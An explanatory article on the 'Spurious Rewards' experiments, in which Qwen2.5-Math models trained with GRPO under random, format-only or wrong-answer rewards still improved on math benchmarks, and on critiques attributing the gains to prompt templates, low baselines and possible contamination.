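# Random and Spurious Rewards in Training Qwen Math Models, and the Contamination Explanation

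## How reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards works

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes a solution, the program rewards it if the final answer is correct, and training makes rewarded solutions more likely. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) reports an experiment that replaced the program with a coin flip when training the math model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model's score on a standard set of math problems still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when training rewarded correct answers.

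### Base models, instruct models and Qwen2.5-Math

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. A base model continues the text it is given. It may well continue a math problem with a solution, because solutions often follow problems in its training text, but it has not been trained to treat the problem as a request. An instruction-tuned model, or instruct model, has been trained further on example questions and answers. Developers wrap these in a chat template, a fixed text that marks the user's question and the model's turn.

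RLVR drew wide attention in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek applied it directly to a base model, without the usual stage of training on worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of a hard American school math competition. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models (neural networks that grade responses) in this training because it had seen models exploit them in large training runs, and a fixed rule that compares two answers looked much harder to exploit.

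Many groups that wanted to study the method on a smaller budget chose a smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's result, lists several such projects, including Mini-R1, which started from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 instruct model, and DeepScaleR, which started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had tuned on its own system's output.

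Qwen2.5-Math is the mathematical branch of that family. Alibaba released it with open weights in September 2024, in base and instruct versions at 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. According to *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the developers continued pretraining the general-purpose Qwen2.5 base models on more than a trillion tokens of mathematical material, including web pages, books, code, exam questions, and many problems and solutions generated by earlier Qwen models. The 7-billion-parameter base model scored 55.4 on the MATH dataset, compared with 51.1 for Qwen2-72B, a general model from the previous generation that is ten times its size. The instruct version scored 83.6 after fine-tuning on worked solutions and a round of reinforcement learning with a learned reward model.

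The base model suited RLVR experiments because it was already good at mathematics and had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues say they chose it for its strong starting performance, its modest computing needs (one of their training runs takes about 24 hours on eight A100 graphics processors), and its use in earlier papers. Each new paper that uses the model gives the next one a reason to use it too, so that results can be compared. By mid-2025, Shao and colleagues could list ten recent studies whose conclusions rested on experiments centred on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

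### The benchmarks and how researchers score them

Three sets of problems recur in these studies. MATH-500 consists of 500 competition-style problems from the 2021 MATH dataset. One problem is to find the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3) in simplest radical form, which is 3√13. The AMC, or American Mathematics Competitions, is a series of contests for school students. The AIME, or American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is harder and is open only to students who did well in the AMC. DeepSeek reported its jump in scores on the AIME.

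The test sets differ considerably in size. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, count 83 problems in the AMC set and 30 in each year's AIME set. One extra correct answer therefore raises a single-attempt score by 0.2 points on MATH-500, 1.2 points on AMC and 3.3 points on AIME. A gain of three points on AIME could come from one problem, but a gain of 21.4 points on MATH-500 amounts to about 107 more problems, far too many to attribute to chance in sampling answers.

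Because a model samples its answers with some randomness, researchers also have to decide how many attempts to count. Pass@1 is the share of problems the model gets right with a single answer. Average@8 estimates the same quantity with less noise by averaging accuracy over eight answers to each problem, so Shao and colleagues use it on the smaller AMC and AIME sets. Pass@k instead measures the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct.

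A model's pass@1 and pass@16 can differ widely. If a model has a one-in-four chance of solving each problem on any attempt, its expected pass@1 and average@8 are both 25%, but its expected pass@16 is 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or about 99%. Training could in principle raise its pass@1 from 25% to nearly 99% just by making the right answer come up more reliably, without enabling it to solve any problem it couldn't already solve in sixteen tries. Wu and colleagues therefore treat the untrained model's pass@16 as a plausible ceiling on what it could already do.

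### One round of GRPO

Most of the studies train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Its designers meant it as a simpler and less computationally demanding variant of an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares a model's responses with one another. A "policy" is the model seen as a set of probabilities over what to write next, and is usually written as π.

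For each question $x$ in a round, a frozen copy of the current model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, samples a group of $G$ responses, $y_1, \dots, y_G$, called rollouts. Shao and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts for each of 64 questions, or 1,024 per round.

A program then compares the final answer in each rollout, which the model has to put in a box, with the reference answer. It gives the rollout a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The reasoning before the box doesn't affect the reward, so a rollout that reaches the right answer through a muddled argument still gets a 1.

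The algorithm then turns rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage of the $i$-th rollout, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. GRPO scores each rollout relative to its group, so a correct answer has a larger advantage when most of the group failed than when most of it succeeded. If all the rollouts are correct, or all are wrong, the numerator is zero for every rollout and the question contributes nothing to the update.

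Training should make a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every token in the response gets the same advantage, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, so a sound step in a failed solution becomes less likely along with the mistake that followed it.

Last comes the update itself. For each token, the algorithm compares the probability under the model now in training, $\pi_\theta$, with the probability under the frozen copy that produced the token:

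$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, $y_{i,t}$ for the $t$-th token of the $i$-th rollout, and $y_{i,<t}$ for the tokens before it. A ratio of 1.1 means that the token has become 10% more likely since the round began. Training adjusts θ to increase the clipped objective:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right]$$

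The sums run over the $G$ rollouts and over the $|y_i|$ tokens in each. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and sampled groups. The clip function returns the ratio unchanged if it is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise returns the nearer limit. The min takes the smaller of the two products.

Without the clip and the min, the objective would keep growing as training raised the probabilities of tokens in rewarded responses, and one lucky group could change the model a lot. Shao and colleagues set ε to 0.2. If a token had a probability of 0.50 when the round began, the objective gains nothing more once that probability rises above 0.60 for a response with a positive advantage, or falls below 0.40 for one with a negative advantage. Clipping limits only the incentive, so updates from other tokens can still push the probability past these thresholds.

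The limits have no effect at the start of a round, when the two models are identical and every ratio equals 1. They begin to matter later because researchers usually make several updates from one batch of rollouts. Shao and colleagues split their 1,024 rollouts into minibatches of 128, which gives eight updates. From the second update onward, the model differs from its frozen copy. After the eighth, the new model replaces $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and the next round begins with new questions.

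The settings vary between studies. Wu and colleagues divide each response's sum by its length so that long responses do not dominate. DeepSeek subtracts a penalty when the model drifts from a reference copy, which Shao and colleagues omit. The value of ε varies most. In the first reinforcement learning stage of the full R1 model, DeepSeek set it to 10, so clipping applied only after a token had become eleven times as likely. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that a low value cuts off the learning signal for many tokens and that a high one can make training unstable.

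### The same rewards by coin flip

Suppose the model gives eight responses to the distance problem above, and four of them reach 3√13. The rewards are four ones and four zeros, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Each correct response therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. If only two were correct, each of those would have an advantage of about +1.73, and each of the other six about −0.58. In both cases the advantages add up to zero, because the formula subtracts the group's mean.

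Now keep the eight responses and hand out the rewards by coin flip. The last two columns show one way the flips could fall.

| Response | Answer | Advantage, correct answers rewarded | Coin-flip reward | Advantage, coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | correct | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | correct | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | correct | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | wrong | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | wrong | −1 | 1 | +1 |
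| 7 | wrong | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 8 | wrong | −1 | 1 | +1 |

In this draw, training would make two correct and two wrong responses more likely, and two of each less likely. Another set of flips would reward different responses. Over all the draws with four heads, each response gets +1 half the time and −1 half the time, which averages to zero.

Eight flips do not always give four heads, but the result holds for any number. If $K$ of the eight come up heads, each response has a $K/8$ chance of being among them. With $s$ again as the standard deviation of the rewards, its expected advantage is

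$$\frac{K}{8}\cdot\frac{1-K/8}{s} + \left(1-\frac{K}{8}\right)\cdot\frac{-K/8}{s} = 0$$

When all eight flips agree, every response has the same reward, so $s$ is zero and the formula is undefined. The algorithm then sets the advantages to zero. Shao and colleagues prove that each response's expected advantage is zero for a coin with any bias. The advantages in a group sum to zero, and every response has the same expected advantage because the rewards are all assigned by the same random process, so that expected advantage must be zero. For a fair coin, Chen and colleagues prove the stronger result that the advantage is symmetric around zero, meaning that an upward push of a given size is exactly as likely as a downward push of the same size.

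When a model gets most of its answers right, most of the random rewards land on correct answers, but so do most of the penalties. If six of eight responses are correct, rewarding by fair coin flip will on average reward three of the six and penalize the other three.

The advantages in the coin-flip column are as large as those in the ordinary one, and every round still changes the model's parameters, but the changes have no preferred direction. Shao and colleagues show that without clipping the expected update is exactly zero, though researchers disagree about how clipping affects this. By this reasoning, a model trained on random rewards should either fluctuate around its starting score or get worse. Chen and colleagues describe a decline as the usual expectation in reinforcement learning, because noise in the reward makes it harder for the model to repeat what works.

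The standard account of RLVR has the same expectation. The reward "decides the direction of RL optimization", in the words of *DeepSeek-R1*, and a checkable reward is valuable because it reliably separates right answers from wrong ones. The post that presented *Spurious Rewards* online called it conventional wisdom that RLVR needs high-quality supervision. By the spring of 2025, other groups had already cast some doubt on that view by reporting large gains from training on a single problem with its correct answer, and from rewarding whichever answer the model gave most often. Both of those rewards still carried some information about which answers were right, unlike a reward assigned by coin flip.

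## The experiments with random, wrong and format-only rewards

Shao and colleagues tested how little information a reward can carry before training stops working. They ran GRPO with the ordinary reward for correct answers, then repeated the run with rewards that carried less and less information about correctness. They took the training questions from the DeepScaleR problem set and tried to keep everything except the reward the same. They left out the entropy term that some groups add to the objective to keep a model's choices varied, so only the reward and the clipped objective guided the training.

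A main run lasted 300 steps, each one round of GRPO, for a total of 19,200 questions and 2,400 updates. The final score was the accuracy at the end of the run, smoothed over ten steps, rather than the best score along the way, so one lucky checkpoint could not have produced the headline result.

### The five rewards

Every reward in the study is either 1 or 0. The ground-truth reward is the usual reward for correct answers, and Shao and colleagues treat it as the upper limit on supervision quality.

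The majority-vote reward uses no reference answers. Before training began, the model answered each training question 64 times, and its most common answer became the label for that question. During training, a response received a reward of 1 if it matched the label. The labels stayed fixed throughout training, even as the model improved. Some labels are wrong, but the most common of 64 answers from a model that is already good at mathematics is often right, so this reward still carries a good deal of information about correctness.

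For the incorrect-label reward, the authors took the same kind of majority-vote labels, kept only the questions whose label was wrong, and trained on those. A response got 1 for matching the wrong answer. It is practical to use mistakes that the model often makes, because if the label were a number the model never produced, every response would get 0 and the model would learn nothing. This run differs from the others in its questions as well as its reward, because it uses only questions on which the model's most common answer is wrong.

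One MATH-500 problem is to convert 999 to base six. The correct answer is 4343, but in one response Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave 4323. Suppose 4323 were the label for a training question like this one, and six of the sixteen rollouts gave 4323, three gave 4343, and seven gave something else. Each of the six would have an advantage of about +1.29, and each of the other ten, including the three correct ones, would have an advantage of about −0.77, so training on this question would push the model away from the correct answer.

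The format reward gives 1 to any response with at least one non-empty box, even if the answer in it is wrong. The standard instructions for Qwen2.5-Math ask the model to put its final answer in a box, so this reward encourages the model to follow an instruction it already has. The training signal fades as the model learns to do this, because when all sixteen responses in a group have a non-empty box, they get the same reward and their advantages are zero.

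The random reward ignores the response. It is 1 with probability γ, which is 0.5 in the main runs.

In their definitions, Shao and colleagues call the majority-vote and format rewards "weak" and only the incorrect-label and random rewards "spurious". Elsewhere they often group format with the spurious rewards. The format reward is spurious in the sense relevant here, because it does not depend on whether the answer is right.

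### Scores on MATH-500 and AMC

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.4% of MATH-500. All five rewards raised that score.

| Reward | Score after 300 steps | Gain in points | Share of the ground-truth gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.5% | 29.1 | 100% |
| Majority vote | 76.5% | 27.1 | 93% |
| Incorrect label | 73.5% | 24.1 | 83% |
| Random | 70.8% | 21.4 | 74% |
| Format | 63.2% | 13.8 | 47% |

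The model scored only five points lower when rewarded for wrong answers instead of right ones, a difference of about 25 problems out of 500. Shao and colleagues report significant gains from every reward within the first 50 training steps, which covered 3,200 questions, although the random reward took longer than the others to reach its full effect.

They offer two hypotheses for why wrong labels might help. First, many wrong answers are close to the right one, as 4323 is to 4343, and a response that reaches such an answer may use a sound method and make only one mistake. Rewarding it then reinforces mostly good reasoning. Second, the incorrect-label reward may work partly as a format reward, because a response can only match the label if the checking program can find an answer in it. Neither hypothesis can explain the random reward, which a response can earn with bad reasoning and no answer.

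The order of the rewards in the table is less certain than the size of the gains. Shao and colleagues also break down each model's answers after 150 steps, when the format-trained model scored 71.4%, a gain of 22.0 points, and the randomly rewarded model scored 65.0%, a gain of 15.6. At step 300, the gains were 13.8 points for format and 21.4 for random. The numbers were different again in an earlier release of the work, where Shao and colleagues described the results as accuracy after 150 steps. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, in a review of recent claims about reinforcement learning, quote that release's abstract as reporting gains of 16.4 points for format, 21.4 for random and 24.6 for incorrect labels.

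The figure for incorrect labels is nearly the same across these sources, but the figures for format and random rewards are hard to reconcile. Either the results of those two runs changed a lot after step 150, or someone swapped two labels in one of the charts. Both rewards produce a gain of more than 13 points in every set of numbers, so the main finding does not depend on which set is right. But it would be unwise to conclude anything from random rewards outperforming format rewards.

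The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which started at 36.2%, also improved with all five rewards. Random rewards worked less well on it, with gains that appeared only after 100 steps and came to 4.9 points on AMC, or about four of the 83 problems.

In the June 2025 text, the 7B model's gains on AMC are 13.8 points from the format reward, 24.1 from incorrect labels and 21.4 from random rewards. These figures are identical to the MATH-500 gains, almost certainly because of an editing slip, so they are not reliable. The AMC plots have no printed values, but they support the paper's general statement that every reward helped on AMC too.

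### Random rewards at different odds

Shao and colleagues repeated the random-reward experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with γ set to 0.7, 0.3, 0.001 and 0, in case the fair coin was a special case. With every value above zero, the model's MATH-500 score fluctuated for a while and then rose. The value of γ affected how soon the score rose, but all these runs ended in a similar range, with reported gains of 15 to 20 points. The paper calls this comparable to the result with ground-truth rewards, which is a generous description because the ground-truth gain is 29.1 points.

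In the most extreme run, γ was 0.001, so on average about one of the 1,024 responses in each round received a reward. That response's question was usually the only one of the 64 with nonzero advantages. The rewarded response had an advantage of about +3.87, and the other fifteen in its group had about −0.26 each. With a fair coin, all sixteen rewards in a group are the same only about three times in 100,000, so nearly every question contributes to every round.

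Over 250 steps, the γ = 0.001 run rewarded roughly 250 responses, all chosen regardless of their content. That seems unlikely to teach a model any new mathematics. The result fits better with the idea that training made the model use something it had learned earlier.

With γ = 0, every response gets a reward of 0, so the model's parameters should not change, and the score stayed where it was. This shows that the gains in the other runs did not come from a quirk in how the team ran the training program or scored the answers. The team also repeated the fair-coin experiment with several random seeds, and under standard GRPO the score rose consistently. The runs without clipping behaved differently, and they are central to the later argument about the cause.

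### AIME 2024 and AIME 2025

Shao and colleagues also tested the trained models on the 2024 AIME, held before Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math, and the 2025 AIME, held afterwards. The 2025 problems could not have been in the model's training data, and the researchers say they used them partly to control for the risk that the models had seen similar problems during pretraining.

On AIME 2024, the results for the 7B model resemble those on MATH-500. The ground-truth reward raised the score by 15.3 points, the format reward by 10.3, and the incorrect-label and random rewards by 10.2 each. Each spurious reward therefore produced about two thirds of the gain from the ground-truth reward.

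On AIME 2025, most of the gains disappeared. The ground-truth reward kept a clear lead, while the other four rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The authors warn that, because the test sets are so small, differences of less than about two points may not mean anything. A gain of 4.5 points equals between one and two problems.

Their explanation is that spurious rewards mainly bring out knowledge that the model gained in pretraining, and that the 2025 problems lie further from that knowledge. Another possibility is that the model had seen the 2024 problems, or close copies of them, and that training helped it recall them. Both explanations predict a drop from 2024 to 2025. The drop is harder to explain if the gains come from a generally useful way of solving problems, since that should help with new problems as well as old ones.

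Two details weaken the comparison. The range for AIME 2025 includes the majority-vote reward, which carries real information about correctness, so spurious rewards are not the only ones that lose most of their gain on the 2025 problems. Shao and colleagues also found lower scores and smaller gains on these problems across all the models they tested, so difficulty may explain some of the difference between the years.

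*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable reward checkers, draws the broader lesson from the dispute that a benchmark older than the model can make almost any reward look useful. The AIME results are consistent with this, but two sets of 30 problems are too few to establish it.

### Eight other models

The authors then applied the same five rewards to eight models outside the Qwen2.5-Math line. Two were general-purpose Qwen2.5 base models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Four were from Meta's Llama 3 family, with a base and an instruct version at both 3 and 8 billion parameters. The last two were versions of OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. One was the base model, and the other had been fine-tuned by its developers on example answers. The authors included OLMo partly because its training data is public, which would let other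 researchers trace the origins of its reasoning patterns.

The summary chart covers four models, including the original one. Besides the five rewards, it has a sixth bar for training on a single problem with its correct answer.

| Model | MATH-500 before training | Smallest to largest change, in points | Signals that lowered the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | +13.8 to +29.1 | none |
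| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | +13.2 to +34.4 | none |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | −11.5 to +7.4 | four of six |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0% | −6.4 to +15.5 | four of six |

The general model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved with every reward signal, and its largest gain exceeded any the math model made. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct gained a little over seven points from each of two informative signals but lost between 2.1 and 11.5 points with the other four, which include all three spurious rewards. OLMo2-7B rose from 9.0% to 24.5% with the ground-truth reward, and no other signal added more than 0.4 points. Its largest loss was 6.4 points, more than two thirds of its starting score.

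The remaining models mostly behaved like others in their families. The fine-tuned OLMo model, which started at 21.4%, got worse with either the format or the incorrect-label reward. Both general Qwen2.5 models clearly improved with every reward except the random one, which worked less reliably. Shao and colleagues found that smaller models were less likely to benefit from spurious rewards, especially random ones. They conjecture that larger models retain more from pretraining that such rewards can bring out.

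On AIME, only three of the eight models made notable gains with any reward. The two Qwen2.5 models gained from some of the weak or spurious rewards. For example, the 1.5B model gained from the format reward and the 7B model from the incorrect-label reward. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct gained only from the ground-truth and majority-vote rewards.

Shao and colleagues infer that the outcome depends on what a model learned in pretraining, because models from the same family share much of their pretraining data and tended to respond alike. The starting scores give this some support. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct began at 36.8% and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at 36.2%, yet spurious rewards harmed the first and helped the second, so having room to improve is evidently not enough.

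The comparison is imperfect, however. The Qwen2.5-Math models received their official instructions, which ask for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer, while the other eight models received only the question. Since the checking program looks for a boxed answer, those eight had to learn to box their answers without being told to. This may partly explain why some of them started with such low scores (Qwen2.5-1.5B solved just 3.0% of MATH-500), but it doesn't explain why their scores then fell under rewards that raised Qwen's. The experiments also used the same training settings for every model, and settings that suit Qwen may not suit Llama or OLMo.

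Three further models had already been trained with reinforcement learning. The instruct versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B hardly improved with any reward, including the ground-truth reward. Shao and colleagues think the models' earlier training had already produced the available gains. If so, the large effects in this study depend on starting from a model whose scores do not yet reflect its full abilities. The third model, a version of Llama called Tulu 3, made small gains on MATH-500 with the ground-truth reward, much as its base model did.

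Later work complicates the conclusion that OLMo does not respond to random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes random-reward training on two states of OLMo-2, called P1 and P2. Given identical rollouts and random rewards, P2 changed more than P1. The paper proposes that random rewards can help when a model can already produce useful behaviour in response to the prompt, because some of the random updates will then happen to reinforce that behaviour. On this view, a model's response to random rewards depends on the state it has reached in training, which can be only roughly inferred from its model family.

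### How the authors' claims changed

The work first appeared as an online post and then, on 12 June 2025, as a full preprint. The Spurious Rewards team announced it in a second post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, which lists what the preprint added. The main additions were tests with several prompts, one of which was meaningless placeholder text.

In the June abstract, Shao and colleagues gave most space to code reasoning, which means writing Python in a solution and predicting its output without running it. They argued that training "must somehow be surfacing" reasoning that the model had learned in pretraining, but left the exact mechanism to future work. In the paper, they connected this to a hypothesis raised by several other groups that, with the amounts of compute common in open research, RLVR may mostly trigger reasoning abilities the base model already has rather than add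 new ones. Random rewards are an extreme test of this hypothesis because they carry no information about which answers are correct.

The ground-truth reward gave the best result on MATH-500 and kept its lead on AIME 2025. Changes in how the model wrote its solutions also suggested to the researchers that it was learning something real from correct labels, so they did not conclude that ordinary RLVR teaches nothing.

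In the revision of 25 February 2026, Shao and colleagues put the explanation for random rewards first. They now attribute the gains from these rewards to a bias that clipping introduces into GRPO, which can strengthen whatever behaviour the model already favours, and they present code reasoning as a case study of one such behaviour. The June version already contained the derivation and an experiment, but in it they called the idea a conjecture and allowed that other factors might contribute. In the revised abstract they are more confident and no longer leave the mechanism to future work. Chen and colleagues, who trained the same model on the same problem set with random rewards, dispute the clipping explanation.

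The revised abstract also says that random rewards can give Qwen models large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements", whereas the June abstract said only that such gains were easy to get. Both versions open by saying that training with spurious rewards can elicit strong mathematical reasoning in certain models. This is compatible with the new statement if "elicit" means getting a model to show, on a single attempt, an ability it already had. Neither abstract mentions contamination, although the authors had pointed out in June that AIME 2025 would be a good place to look for it.

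The paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In their summary for that version, Shao and colleagues recommend testing new methods on several model families and running spurious rewards as a control. The June paper contained both suggestions, but its abstract mentioned only the first and said that future work should "possibly" follow it. Under the later, stronger advice, a team that gains 20 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a new reward would first have to show that a random reward produces a smaller gain.

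## How much of the gain comes from answer format and a low starting score

Shao and colleagues measured every MATH-500 gain of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from a starting score of 49.4%. The simplest explanation of the gains is that this score was too low because the test conditions hid part of what the untrained model could do. Some of its responses repeated themselves or ended without a boxed answer, and the text wrapped around each question may have kept it from solving problems in its usual way. On this account, training fixed the mismatch between the model and the test conditions, which would not require a reward to carry much information about mathematics.

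### An audit of published starting scores

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made this case in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025). They examined seven widely shared papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, the paper on training with a single problem, and three that rewarded a model for its own confidence. For each, they compared the untrained model's reported score with the score in Qwen's own releases or in a study by Hochlehnert and colleagues, which tried to reproduce published results under standard conditions. Most of the papers reported a much lower starting score than these sources did. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in these sources.

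Hochlehnert and colleagues measured an accuracy of 64.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, about 15 points above the 49.4% reported by Shao and colleagues. In the discussion under the forum version of *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations*, the auditors added two more figures from reinforcement learning papers, 64.8% from *Absolute Zero* and 63.6% from *SimpleRL-Zoo*. The standard error is about two points for 500 problems at an accuracy near 64%, so these three scores agree within noise, but the 49.4% is too low to agree with them.

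If 64.3% is the right starting point, the random reward's final score of 70.8% is a gain of 6.5 points instead of 21.4. The gain is 9.2 points for the incorrect-label reward and 14.2 for the ground-truth reward, while the format reward's final score is 1.1 points below the starting point. But these differences compare scores from two test setups, because Shao and colleagues tested the trained models with the same prompt that gave the untrained model 49.4%.

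A commenter on the forum version objected that a better setup might also add 15 points to the trained models, in which case the gains would survive. The commenter also found 49% believable, since Qwen's developers had reported only 55.4% for the base model. The auditors replied that the 55.4% was for the full MATH dataset, not MATH-500. They agreed that someone should ideally score all the models in one setup, but as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. They also argued that if changing the test settings can raise accuracy, a rise in accuracy is poor evidence of better reasoning. The commenter settled on the milder criticism that the papers offered too little evidence for their conclusions.

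The prompts also differ in some of the audit's comparisons. Qwen's official scores come from few-shot prompts, which put worked examples before the question, while some of the RL papers gave no examples. Chandak and colleagues concede that this is not fully fair, but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should still beat a prompt that requires no training.

The closest thing to a reply from the criticized researchers is the Spurious Rewards team's post announcing its June preprint. The team doesn't mention the audit there, but it acknowledges that language models are sensitive to prompts, so papers report different starting scores and their absolute numbers are less comparable. The prompt tests in the preprint partly address the commenter's objection.

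### What the chat template does to a base model

Wu and colleagues measured starting scores in four ways, combining two decoding methods with two ways of presenting the question. In greedy decoding, the model takes the most probable token at every step and gives a single answer. In sampling, it generates sixteen answers, and the score is their average accuracy. They gave the model each question either inside the official chat template or without a template. The token limit was always 4,096, so the numbers in each row below differ only in decoding method, template or both.

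| Model | Greedy, no template | Greedy, template | Average of 16, no template | Average of 16, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.2% | 50.6% | 68.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.6% | 40.0% | 66.2% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6% | 82.2% | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.8% | 72.2% | 74.9% | 73.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.6% | 38.8% | 39.6% | 38.2% |

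The decoding method changes scores by at most four points. The template lowers the scores of the two Qwen base models by 20 to 28 points, but lowers no instruct model's score by more than five. Wu and colleagues attribute this difference to training, since Alibaba tuned the instruct models on text in this template and the base models had never been trained on it.

They then repeated the spurious-reward experiments and plotted the trained model's score against the untrained model's greedy score without the template. The trained model's score rose to roughly that level and stayed there. They concluded that most of the apparent gain is adaptation to the template. They also took the result as a sign that the model was recalling answers, but a model that solved 72% of the problems by reasoning when given the bare question would produce the same curve. Their argument for recall therefore needs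 other evidence, such as their tests with truncated problems.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported the template effect in March, before the dispute over random rewards began. With greedy decoding and a 3,000-token limit, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 69.0% on MATH-500 with no template, 61.6% with four worked examples, 50.6% with Qwen's template and 0% with the template DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 61.8% with no template and 33.0% with Qwen's. Both groups got exactly 50.6% for the larger model with Qwen's template. Without a template, their scores differ by three points, perhaps because Liu and colleagues cut responses off sooner.

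Liu and colleagues base their explanation on Alibaba's pretraining data, which included question-and-answer pairs from chat models. If the developers joined each question and its answer into one continuous text, then a bare question best matches what the model was trained on, and any template would move it away from that format. In another experiment, consistent with this explanation, they gave several base models 500 questions from the MATH training set and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response answered the question or merely continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time without a template, while the Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with a suitable one. Liu and colleagues warn that a base model like Qwen2.5 is already close to an instruction-tuned model, so it is a doubtful choice for reproducing DeepSeek's result. They also report that a badly matched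 template can destroy reasoning ability that reinforcement learning then rebuilds.

The models that gained from spurious rewards were the ones with large template gaps. The gap is large for the two Qwen base models and small for the three instruct models. But this comparison covers only five models, and the Qwen instruct models' earlier reinforcement learning could explain their flat results equally well.

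The gap also shrinks on the newer competition problems. When Wu and colleagues average over sixteen answers per problem, dropping the template adds 14.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AMC, 6.9 on AIME 2024 and 3.3 on AIME 2025. Repairing the template mismatch would therefore bring smaller gains on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, in the same direction as the drop Shao and colleagues saw with spurious rewards. This is weak support, though, because the 3.6-point difference between the two years is only about one problem.

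### Five prompts, one of them meaningless

Shao and colleagues tested the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five prompts and measured both its accuracy and the share of responses in which the checking program could find an answer.

| Prompt | MATH-500 accuracy | Responses with a readable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2% | 85.4% |
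| Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| LaTeX placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The default prompt uses the system message to tell the model to reason step by step and box its final answer. The SimpleRL-Zoo prompt puts the same sentence after the question and fills the system message with a stock phrase about being a helpful assistant. This change raised the score by 13.8 points, to within half a point of the 63.6% that *SimpleRL-Zoo* reports. The prompt from Hochlehnert and colleagues brought the score within three points of the 64.3% they report. So most of the discrepancy that Chandak and colleagues found comes from the prompt, and Shao and colleagues could reproduce the higher scores themselves.

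The last prompt is lorem ipsum, the placeholder Latin text, and is about as long as the prompt from Hochlehnert and colleagues. It has nothing to do with mathematics and does not ask for a boxed answer. It raised the score by 19.4 points without any training, more than any of the sensible prompts did. Shao and colleagues add that randomly picked filler text does not always help, so the 19.4-point gain is the result for one passage they singled out. Even so, if irrelevant text can raise a model's score that much, its starting score is unreliable.

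The second column of the table limits how much of the gain can come from missing answers alone. With the default prompt, the program found no readable answer in 21.1% of responses. The readable answers were right 62.6% of the time (49.4 divided by 78.9). If training had made every answer readable, and the newly readable ones had been right equally often, the score would have risen by 13.2 points, to 62.6%. The format reward raised it by 13.8 points. If every unreadable response had contained a correct answer, which is hardly plausible, the score would have reached 70.5%, just below the 70.8% from random rewards and well below the 78.5% from correct ones.

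Something besides the readability of the answers must have improved, and comparing prompts supports this. The placeholder text produced fewer readable answers than the prompt from Hochlehnert and colleagues but scored seven points higher. Of the answers the program could read, 82% were right with the placeholder and 63% with the default prompt. The prompt evidently affects how well the model solves problems as well as how it presents its answers. Shao and colleagues also doubt that format-following explains much of the difference between prompts.

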